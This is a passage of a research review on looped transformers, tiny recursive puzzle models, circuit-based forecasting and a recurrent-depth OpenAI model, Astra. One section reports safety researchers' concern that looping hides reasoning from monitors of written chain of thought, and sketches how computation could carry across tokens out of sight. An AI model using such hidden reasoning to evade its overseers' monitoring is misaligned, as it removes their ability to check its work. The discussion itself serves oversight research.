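| Model | Distinct layers | Layer passes per token | Equal to the looped model in |
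|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 12 | 36 | |
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 12 | 12 | parameters |
| Ordinary, 36 layers | 36 | 36 | computation |

If the looped model beats the ordinary 12-layer model, the extra passes help, but a deeper model might do better with the same computation. If it also beats the 36-layer model, looping worked better than adding distinct layers.

### A hierarchy inspired by the brain

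Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented a small looped model (HRM for short) with 27 million parameters. It has two modules, each a small transformer with its own state. The low-level module updates its state z_L at every step, using the puzzle x and the high-level state z_H. The high-level module updates z_H only once every few steps:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times

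z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

Wang and colleagues argued that an ordinary looped network reaches a fixed point too early, after which more loops add nothing. In HRM, every change to the high-level state gives the low-level module a new fixed point to move towards. They compared this design to the brain, with the high-level module doing slow planning and the low-level module doing fast, detailed work.

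The two modules run inside an outer loop. After each prediction, the model can feed its states back in and predict again, up to 16 times. Training penalises errors in each prediction, and a learned halting function determines when the loop stops.

HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples. It had trained on about 1,000 puzzles and no ordinary text, yet it beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which scored 34.5%. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size scored 21.0%. HRM also solved 55.0% of very hard Sudokus and 74.5% of large mazes, while the ordinary transformer solved none of either.

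Wang and colleagues had introduced the hierarchy and the learned halting together, so their comparison couldn't show whether the hierarchy alone had nearly doubled the ARC score, as it seemed to have done.

The researchers also looked for a hierarchy inside the trained model by measuring how many directions each module's state varies in. Their measure, the participation ratio, is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 4 if it is spread evenly over four. After training on Sudokus, it was about 90 for the high-level module and 30 for the low-level one. With random weights, both were near 41. Training makes the two modules different, but the researchers call this evidence correlational, and it doesn't show that the model's performance depends on the difference.

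### Putting an ordinary transformer in its place

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, describes tests by the organisation that runs the benchmark. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first result impressive for such a small model, then changed parts of the system to see where the score came from:

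| Change | Result on the public puzzles |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of equal size replaces the two modules | within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two outer loops instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight outer loops instead of one | about twice the score |
| Training with up to 16 outer loops instead of one, but testing with one | more than 15 points higher |
| Training only on the 400 puzzles used for evaluation | 31% instead of 41% |
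| 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | within 4% of the best score |

In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the outer loop and the training data affected performance far more than the hierarchy did. With a single outer loop, HRM and an ordinary transformer performed about equally well.

The fourth row also shows why retraining can give a different answer from ablation. A model trained with many outer loops did well even when it ran only one at test time, and running more at test time helped less. Someone who switched off the outer loop in a finished HRM would have seen a modest drop in performance and might have concluded that the loop wasn't very important. ARC Prize had to train models without the loop to see that its main benefit comes during training.

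The transformer baseline in the original paper may also have scored poorly because it lacked the outer loop. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that HRM scored only 19% in ARC Prize's tests when training corrected a single prediction, close to the original baseline's 21.0%. With the outer loop, the ordinary transformer reached 35.7% and HRM 39.0%. This explanation is uncertain because Wang and colleagues describe the baseline's training setup as identical to HRM's, which would include the outer loop.

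During training, HRM learns a vector for each puzzle's ID number, and at test time this vector determines which rule the model applies. The model is never given a puzzle's examples and its test question together. It trains on the evaluation puzzles' examples but not on their test answers, so this isn't cheating, but it can't be used on a puzzle whose ID it hasn't trained on. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that giving the model the examples directly had worked well on larger datasets, but that IDs worked much better on ARC's small dataset. ARC Prize did not check this.

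The five-point gap probably overstates what the hierarchy adds on these puzzles, because HRM used more computation than the transformer and ARC Prize hadn't tuned the transformer's settings. But ARC puzzles may be a poor test of the hierarchy, because Wang and colleagues found that extra computation at test time helped a lot on Sudokus and hardly at all on ARC, where most solutions need only a few transformations.

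### One tiny network instead of two

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the hierarchy on Sudokus with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces both modules with a single two-layer network. TRM still has two states, but they are easier to interpret. State y is the current answer, and state z contains the working so far. The network updates z six times, then uses it to update y once.

TRM beat HRM on all four sets of puzzles with about a quarter of the parameters or fewer. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 87.4% on Sudokus, from 74.5% to 85.3% on mazes, from 40.3% to 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 5.0% to 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. To find out which choices mattered, Jolicoeur-Martineau trained versions that each changed one of them:

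| Version of TRM | Accuracy on Sudokus |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4% |
| Four layers with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| Attention instead of an MLP to connect the squares | 74.7% |
| Fewer repetitions | 73.7% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut for calculating gradients | 56.5% |

Giving each state its own network, as HRM does, lowered accuracy on Sudoku even though it doubled the number of parameters. This is better evidence against the two-module design than the ARC result, because repetition clearly helps on Sudoku.

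The biggest effect came from changing the training method rather than a component. To save memory, HRM calculates gradients only through the last update of each module, which would be justified if the states had reached a fixed point by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that they usually haven't. When trained with a similar shortcut, TRM scored about the same as HRM, so most of TRM's advantage on Sudoku may come from better gradients.

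The best component also depends on the task. The version without attention was best on Sudokus, but it solved no mazes and scored 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 44.6% for the version with attention. A Sudoku always has the same 81 squares, so fixed connections between them work well, but the mazes and ARC puzzles use grids of up to 900 squares.

Retraining can show that a part helps without showing how. Jolicoeur-Martineau thinks that a model with only one state has to store its answer alongside its intermediate work, which leaves less room for reasoning. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a competing explanation behind the Simple Recursive Model, that the separate answer state, y, helps mainly by giving the network access to earlier steps. That model therefore uses a single state and a direct connection from an earlier state. The drop to 71.9% is compatible with both explanations.

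Part of TRM's ARC score also comes from outside the network. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that running the model on 1,000 altered versions of a puzzle and choosing the answer by majority vote added 10.75 percentage points. Replacing the correct puzzle ID with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero, so TRM depends on the IDs as much as HRM does.

### More loops, more layers or more memory

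HRM and TRM solve puzzles but can't generate text. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) tested looping in small language models with about 200 million parameters, and compared the looped models with both ordinary models in the first table. Each layer in the looped models can run up to three, five or seven times, and a learned halting function determines how much each pass counts.

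They also added memory banks, which are sets of learned vectors that a layer can look up. Each layer has 1,024 of its own and shares another 512 with the other layers. The vectors don't change after training, so they add room for knowledge without adding any passes. All the models trained on about 14 billion tokens of educational web text:

| Model | Distinct layers | Accuracy on everyday knowledge | Maths, bits per byte |
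|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| Up to three loops | 12 | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| Ordinary, equal computation | 36 | 52.3% | 1.801 |
| Up to three loops and memory | 12 | 51.1% | 1.616 |
| Ordinary, equal computation to the model with memory | 36 | 53.5% | 1.761 |

Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The looped model beat an ordinary model with three times as many layers on maths, but did worse on questions about everyday knowledge, even when allowed seven loops instead of three. Frey and colleagues conclude that looping helps a model work with information, but storing more knowledge requires more parameters.

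The maths result is weaker than it looks because, as Frey and colleagues acknowledge, predicting the text of a solution isn't the same as solving the problem. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) mentions a similar pattern in earlier research, where looped models trained from scratch did worse at predicting text than ordinary models using the same amount of computation, but did well at reasoning.

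The evidence that memory helps with everyday knowledge is also limited. The table shows the best of three versions, which differed only in how far the memory was switched on at the start of training. The other two scored 47.2% and 48.1%, both below the looped model without memory. Bits per byte on the same questions improved in all three, but only from 0.813 to between 0.794 and 0.810. An ordinary 12-layer model with extra parameters to match the memory scored 45.9%, less than the smaller model in the table's first row, so differences of one or two points may well be noise.

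### Repeating layers in a finished model

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so several groups have tried adding loops to existing ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, repeat a few middle layers without changing any weights. Repeating them in the ordinary way usually makes a model worse, so they take a smaller step each time. If g is the group of layers and K the number of repetitions, they apply this update K times:

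x ← x + (1/K)(g(x) − x)

Suppose x is a number that starts at 0, and g(x) = 0.5x + 4. One normal pass gives 4, the kind of value the later layers received during training. Running g twice gives 6. With K = 2, the first step goes halfway from 0 to 4, giving 2. At 2, g would give 5, so the second step goes halfway from 2 to 5, giving 3.5. The smaller steps keep the result closer to what the later layers normally receive.

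Chen and colleagues treat a layer as one large step along a smooth curve, and several smaller steps should follow that curve more accurately. This explains why smaller steps do less damage than simply repeating the layer, but not why they should improve the model. Training fitted the later layers to the result of one large step, so following the curve more accurately could just as easily make the predictions worse.

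Repeating some layers reportedly raised the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, by 2.64 percentage points. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highlighted gain is 1.14 points on a different test, CommonsenseQA. The choice of layers matters a lot. In a smaller Qwen3 model, repeating four middle layers raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, repeating six lowered it by 0.82 and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.73.

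When a mixture-of-experts model repeats a whole group of layers, the router receives a slightly different vector on each pass and may pick different experts. Repeating one layer at a time with the same experts avoids this, but it doesn't always improve scores. In Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, it changed a loss of 1.45 points on a science test to a gain of 0.51. An older Qwen model did worse with it on another test, going from a gain of 1.00 points to a loss of 1.40.

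*Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes an independent test from October 2026 by Digisensus, a company in Vilnius. The test repeated middle layers in Qwen3.8-27B and in a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters. No setting improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro by more than chance would explain. In the larger model, the most promising of 34 settings raised accuracy by 0.7 points on 1,000 questions but lowered it by 0.2 points on 2,000 new ones.

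This is a company's blog post about two models, but the checks were careful. When Digisensus ran the extra passes and discarded their results, the answers matched those of the same model without repetition, so the modified software wasn't distorting the scores. The test also confirmed that small steps do less damage than plain repetition and that the first layers can't be repeated safely. But the two models use newer kinds of layer than the models Chen and colleagues tested, so size may not be the only reason for the lack of gain.

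In Digisensus, repeating certain layers raised the probability of the correct answer letter, a result that was almost misinterpreted. The probability rose mainly because the larger model had become less likely to begin its answer with a word such as "To", which made all the letters more likely, including the wrong ones. In one setting, the letters' total probability rose by 7.75 points, while the correct letter's share of that total rose by only 0.15.

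### A looped model and its unlooped twin

If a looped model has had extra training, any difference between it and the model it came from could come from the training rather than the loop. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore trained a version of each looped model without the loop, on the same data and for the same number of steps. They also checked whether this version could make better use of the loop's extra computation, for instance by writing longer answers.

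Repeating m of a model's N layers makes each token (N + m)/N times as expensive. Their smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 24 layers and repeats six, so each token costs 1.25 times as much. These are the average scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 after a short period of training on reasoning texts:

| Model | Twin | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
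| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model gained from the loop, and it did so in all four training runs. In longer training runs, the 4-billion-parameter model and its twin averaged the same 59.7% on a harder set of tests. The larger models might have had little room to improve on the original tests, but the harder set did leave room, because the unlooped 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points higher than the 4-billion one on the hardest tests in that set.

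Part of the small model's gain came from finishing more of its answers. Small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. A rule that ends the reasoning early enough to leave room for an answer raised the unlooped version's score from 44% to 54%, a larger gain than the loop gave. When both models used the rule, the looped one still scored higher with equal computation, at 57.3% against 54.8%. Applying the rule to only one model would have made the loop look useless or much better than it is.

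*RecurTrace* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a different method. Compared with a model trained on the same budget, plain looping reduced prediction error at 0.6 billion parameters but increased it at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. With a memory mechanism added to the loop, the error was lower at all four sizes, though by only 0.02 nats (a unit of prediction error) at 8 billion.

The larger models may simply not have trained long enough to use a loop. Sukthanker and Cameron spent at most 0.5 billion tokens on this stage, and they note that successful conversions have used tens of billions. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes one with Qwen3-1.7B, using 60 billion tokens of selected instruction data:

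| Model | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, same extra training without a loop | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with a loop | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, same extra training without a loop | 49.5% |

The looped model beat its unlooped counterpart, but Qwen3-4B was far better and needs about as much compute to run. A loop like this makes sense only if there isn't enough memory for the larger model. The training data also mattered, since a second conversion with 84 billion tokens of web text changed most scores by less than two points.

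Looping may work better when a model is trained with it from the start than when it is added later. Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, got better results by training it from scratch than by converting an ordinary model. He also describes a comparison of looped and ordinary models trained with equal computation, in which the ordinary model was best at the smallest size and the looped models caught up at larger sizes.

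Sukthanker and Cameron found the opposite, but they added passes to a model that kept all its layers. In a looped model trained from scratch, repeated layers replace distinct ones, and a small model may need the extra parameters that distinct layers provide.

### Experts make the opposite trade

Looping adds computation without adding parameters. Replacing an MLP block with experts adds many parameters but little computation, because the model uses only a small share of them for each token. If knowledge depends mainly on parameters and reasoning on computation, experts should help more with remembering than with reasoning. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) reached this conclusion before most of today's large mixture-of-experts models existed.

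The pruning results from Lasby and colleagues fit this idea, since deleting half the experts hurt Qwen3-30B-A3B far more on multiple-choice questions than on maths. However, for the maths test they kept the experts that mattered most on maths text, and pruning can't show how a dense model trained on the same data would have performed.

Adding parameters can also hurt performance when data is scarce. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced TRM's MLP with a mixture of experts, and the model did far worse on new puzzles, which she attributes to too much capacity. TRM learned from about 1,000 puzzles, so this result is weak evidence about language models trained on trillions of tokens.

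To test whether a model benefits from learning which expert to use, researchers would have to train two models with the same experts and data, one with a learned router and one that assigns tokens by a fixed or random rule. If the second did equally well, the benefit would come from the extra parameters rather than the router's choices. Giving a finished model a random router wouldn't settle this, because each expert has adapted to the tokens it received in training and would do badly on others. DeepSeek-V4 uses a fixed rule in its first three expert layers, so a large model can work without learned routing there, but we can't tell whether the rule helps or hurts performance without an otherwise identical model that learns its routing in those layers.

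## Does knowledge of the parts predict what a whole model can do?

Retraining a model without a part shows what the part adds, but only after someone has built and tested both versions, whereas a forecast has to come before the test. A fair evaluation of the forecast should involve inputs or models that were not used to find the parts, and compare it with a forecast made by someone who has not looked inside the model.

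Simple forecasts are often hard to beat. If a model solves 90% of addition problems, someone who predicts success every time will be right 90% of the time. A forecast based on the model's neurons would add nothing if it were right 88% of the time, even though that sounds impressive. Other forecasts that don't require looking inside the model could use the scores of earlier models or the model's confidence in its output.

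Two older results come close to this. Zhong and colleagues could tell from the Pizza formula which sums a network using a single circle would get wrong, and Wang and colleagues used the name circuit in GPT-2 small to predict errors when both names are repeated. But each forecast concerned one narrow behaviour, and nobody compared it with a forecast made without looking inside the model.

### Does "two plus five" use the same circuit as "2 + 5"?

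Language models are much better at arithmetic in digits than in words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's circuits can be used to predict which formats its arithmetic skill carries over to. They gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

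To find the circuit for each format, the researchers paired every problem with a version that has the opposite signs, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and recorded the model's answers to both. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron, at the last token of the prompt, contributes to the model's preference for one answer over the other. Because the method uses the model's own answers, it needs no answer key and works even when the model is wrong. The circuit consists of the top 1% of neurons by estimated contribution.

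They measured overlap as Li and Subramani did (shared neurons divided by neurons in either circuit). The last column converts this into the approximate share of each circuit that the two have in common:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
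| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

Two random circuits of this size would overlap by about 1%. The models do better in the formats with more overlap. This is a weak test of forecasting, though, because there are only three formats to rank. Someone who knew only that models usually train on far more English than Italian might have guessed much of the ranking.

Predictions for single problems are more informative. For each problem written in words, De Varda and colleagues added up the estimated contributions of the digit-circuit neurons and called the sum the loading. The loading correlated with whether the model answered correctly, and the median correlation across models was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. For a model that solves 36% of the problems, a correlation of 0.38 means that the loading is on average about 0.8 standard deviations higher on solved problems than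 on unsolved ones, which still leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups.

The loading predicted failure better than success. Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low. The model was more likely to be right when it was high, but still often failed.

Since attribution patching is only an estimate, the researchers also patched the digit circuit directly. They ran the model on the problem with opposite signs, copied in the circuit's activations from the original problem, and measured how much of the original preference came back. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, more of it came back on problems the model solved than on problems it got wrong. Random neurons from the same layers predicted success much less well.

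Circuits for one task often matter to other tasks too, so the shared neurons might serve a general function, such as producing any number. A further test on Llama-3.1-8B is some evidence against this. A circuit found using digit problems the model had solved correlated with success at 0.30 to 0.38 in the three languages. A circuit found using problems it had got wrong correlated at only −0.05 to 0.11, although neurons that produce any number should have been active in both cases. However, the first circuit came from 1,600 problems and the second from 400, so part of the difference could be noise.

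### Comparison with the model's own uncertainty

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If each has 0.5, it is 0.69. Anyone who can see the output probabilities can calculate it without knowing anything about circuits.

De Varda and colleagues compared the loading with entropy and three other predictors in Llama-3.1-8B. The predictors partly duplicate one another, so the researchers averaged what each one added over every order in which they could enter the analysis. These are the shares of the variation in correctness that they credited to the loading and to entropy:

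| Format | Digit-circuit loading | Entropy before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy predicted slightly better than the loading in English and clearly better in the other two languages. The loading still added information that none of the other predictors provided, so the best forecast would use both. The loading also did at least as well as two trained probes, but those had been trained only on digit problems. A probe trained on marked Spanish problems might have done better on Spanish.

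This is evidence that knowing the parts can improve a forecast. The forecast is limited, though, because researchers have to run the model on a problem before they can calculate the loading. They can then estimate whether the answer is right, which is useful when there is no answer key, but they can't predict how the model would do on a kind of problem it hasn't been given.

De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the method works or when it should fail, and they don't know what calculation the shared neurons perform. They suggest using the method where a model is strong in one format and weak in another, for instance using its circuit for Python to predict which programs it can write in a rare programming language. The method's main attraction was that it didn't need correct answers, but without a theory, someone would first have to check its forecasts against correct answers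 in the new area.

### From one model to the next

The same data can be used to test whether a circuit helps predict the skill of a different model. Across the 13 models, the overlap between the digit and English circuits correlated with accuracy in English at 0.75. A correlation that strong would reduce the typical error in predicting a model's accuracy by about a third, compared with always guessing the average. With so few models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The measured correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, and the Italian result could be due to chance.

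Larger models may also have both more overlap and better accuracy. A fair test would therefore compare overlap with a model's size and its accuracy in digits. The comparison with entropy can't answer this question, because it compares problems within a single model.

De Varda and colleagues cite only a few earlier attempts to predict performance from circuits. In the closest one, Sun (2025) measured how stable a model's circuit was across different kinds of arithmetic problem and used this to predict the model's accuracy on each kind.

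Researchers can't transfer the digit circuit directly from one model to another, because neuron 500 in one has no special connection to neuron 500 in the other. De Varda and colleagues had to locate the circuit in each model separately. Types of component are more consistent across models. Fine-tuned models mostly keep the retrieval heads of the model they came from, and researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes. But the importance of a type can change, as it does for early attention layers in Qwen-based models and for induction heads in looped ones. Someone forecasting the abilities of a new transformer could expect it to contain induction heads, but would have to measure how much it relies on them.

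### Astra and the depth of its computation

The architecture might also help predict an ability directly. A model with more layers in sequence can carry out more steps before it produces a token, so its depth should help predict how well it reasons without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is an interesting case.

The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports that researchers who monitor written reasoning worry that looping will hide more of a model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but according to Gizmodo he didn't deny that Astra uses recurrent depth.

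*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not give the number of loops, and the article's figure of three or four is a guess. Kahn reports that OpenAI promised more detail later.

### Questions answered without written reasoning

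Rohan Subramani (2026) tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 questions that require several facts in a row. The prompt told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens in any of each model's 540 answers. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

Four of the questions build on one another. Each asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. An airport bears the inventor's name, and the questions describe the city it serves more and more indirectly:

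| Description of the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20% on the last question, which adds only the fact that Einstein was born in Ulm. Each figure comes from 20 or 50 answers, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two models is large.

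*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a broader test, with 37 sets of tasks, of what models can do without chain of thought ("no-CoT"). A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. GPT-5.5, another earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 3 minutes.

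These horizons are very uncertain. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so too few tasks were hard enough to show where it starts to fail. The 31 sets with short answers gave a horizon of 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary sets of tasks that take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would fail them all, cut it to about 19 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon could be anywhere from under one minute to 62 minutes.

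Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. It scored 92% on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, but its lead on Sudokus was much smaller, at 31% to 25%. Some of the gain may come from Astra's prompt, which differed from GPT-5.5's and made it easier to get answers without reasoning.

Another tester gave the models long lists of instructions such as b = b − d and asked for the final value of one variable. Astra's horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. The tester then found that Astra could sometimes guess the result without doing every step. On new versions of the test designed to prevent this, Astra's horizon was about three times that of the other models.

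### Two forecasts that would have missed

Someone who ignored Astra's internal structure would have expected much less of it. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the time horizon without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. The researchers who tested Astra had earlier estimated, using data up to April 2026, that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 (their median estimate), and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the bottom of Astra's range is above 7 minutes.

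Knowing Astra's depth wouldn't have given a better forecast. Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on the test problems, because he found the reported horizon of 30 minutes hard to reconcile with Pachocki's statement. He dropped this explanation after Astra also did well on questions he had just made up, though it could still explain the results on some published tests.

A "factor of two" in depth does not necessarily mean a factor of two in ability. According to the depth theorems, if a model can combine steps in pairs, doubling its depth can roughly square the number of steps it can handle. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* mentions an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon. If that were right, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. But according to the article, several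 other differences between the models could have affected the estimate, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. A forecaster using this rule and Pachocki's statement would have predicted a range of abilities too wide to be useful.

### Why Astra may be better without writing

Subramani's preferred explanation is the loop. If models look up facts mainly in their early and middle layers, an ordinary model may find that Einstein was born in Ulm only after it has passed the layers it needs to look up which river runs through the city. A looped model passes through some of the same layers again, which gives it another chance to look up the river. This fits results from small looped models that learned to follow one or two connections per loop, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test it in Astra. Raschka thinks looping matters less and calls it "just a tiny architectural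 tweak".

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, links the improvement to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He writes that models have become much smarter, even without written reasoning, as pretraining has improved. According to Subramani, OpenAI also attributes the improvement to greater intelligence and not recurrence. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain how the model fits more steps into one answer. The objection is reasonable, but the two explanations are compatible. A loop only makes a second lookup possible, and the model still has to learn to use it. A larger model might also store the same fact in several layers, which would give it a second chance to look up the fact without a loop.

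Another possibility is that Astra carries a calculation from one token to the next in what it stores for each token. In an ordinary transformer, an attention head can read only what the layers below it computed at earlier positions, so information can return to the bottom of the network only as text. Some looped models, including the one Geiping and colleagues built, can save memory by letting later loops overwrite what earlier loops stored. If such a model runs ten loops with storage for five, the first loop at one token can read what the sixth loop produced at the token before. The calculation could then continue for roughly five more loops with every token, regardless of what text the model produces. Nothing published about Astra shows whether it works like this.

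*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable steps in between. With overwritten storage, that computation could run through many tokens, so a small depth per token wouldn't limit it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a specific measure of this depth that companies could report. Pachocki didn't specify whether his figure applies to one token or to a whole answer.

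Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, also pointed out that the figure may describe a setting that OpenAI could easily raise. A higher setting might not help, since many looped models get worse when they run for more loops than they did in training.

OpenAI could distinguish between some of these explanations by running Astra with fewer loops, or by training an otherwise identical model without loops, as Sukthanker and Cameron did for smaller models. The outside tests are good evidence that Astra can do more without written reasoning, but they can't show which part is responsible, because the models compared differ in training and probably in size, as well as in any looping.

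### The same model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

Even a complete account of the network could fail to predict a benchmark score, because most tests run the model through a harness. The harness is the software that sends the model each new situation, carries out its replies and controls what it can still see of its earlier work.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results for Astra with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for all companies and lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense a long history instead of cutting it off:

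| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

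A similar effect had already appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

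The components help explain why the harness matters so much. An attention head can retrieve an earlier observation only if it is still in the model's input. If the harness has deleted the move that revealed how a door opens, even perfect retrieval heads can't find it. But studying those heads wouldn't show that the harness would delete that move.

Neither test shows how much each feature contributes. That would require running Astra with only one of the features switched on. Preserved reasoning seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Astra gained 61.5 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little reasoning to preserve.

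The harness also affects comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had used the adapter and Sol the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

Both harnesses are useful. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models under equal conditions and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. In a third setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. Astra built its own maze solvers and game simulators, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Much of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score also came from outside the part that had attracted attention. A forecast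 of what a model can do therefore has to specify the software around it.

### Are the valuable abilities the ones we can't explain?

Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that human-readable rules can't capture. Rules that described the model's behaviour on every input, which is what Cheng means by a full explanation, would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built from the if-then rules of human specialists. Expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models, so the rules can't cover everything a language model does.

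The argument has a gap where it moves from one kind of rule set to another. The expert systems of the 1980s were weak partly because people had to interview specialists and write every rule by hand. A rule set derived from a trained model could be millions of times larger and might contain rules that no specialist ever thought of. It would have the same form as those old programs without their limits. It might be too long for anyone to understand, but that is a different objection.

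Cheng replies that separate rules, however many, can't capture expert knowledge, because it involves many quantities that continuously affect one another. But such quantities can have short descriptions. The height of the tide depends on the moon, the sun and the shape of the coast together, yet harbour authorities publish tide tables years ahead. The network that adds modulo 113 also works with continuous quantities, and Nanda and colleagues could replace most of its neurons with sines and cosines.

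The conclusion is also stronger than the argument supports. If no set of rules covers everything a model does, some of its behaviour remains unexplained, but that doesn't mean everything valuable is in the unexplained part. Arithmetic, for example, is valuable, and researchers can explain at least some of how small networks do it.

A more cautious version of this claim is easier to defend. Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. Pachocki's essay takes a similar view, comparing the study of these models to neuroscience, where researchers can discover small mechanisms but the system's overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". Cheng accepts that partial explanations are still worth having. They may be enough for forecasting, since a forecast can be useful without being right every time. De Varda and colleagues predicted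 many failures without knowing the algorithm.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a hierarchy of mechanisms within a model. Near the bottom are memorised passages and shortcuts based on surface patterns. Higher up are features that unite many descriptions of one thing, then connections between features that represent facts. At the top are compact circuits that apply a general principle, as in modular addition. They argue that a single model can use several of these mechanisms at once, and that the higher ones don't replace the lower ones.

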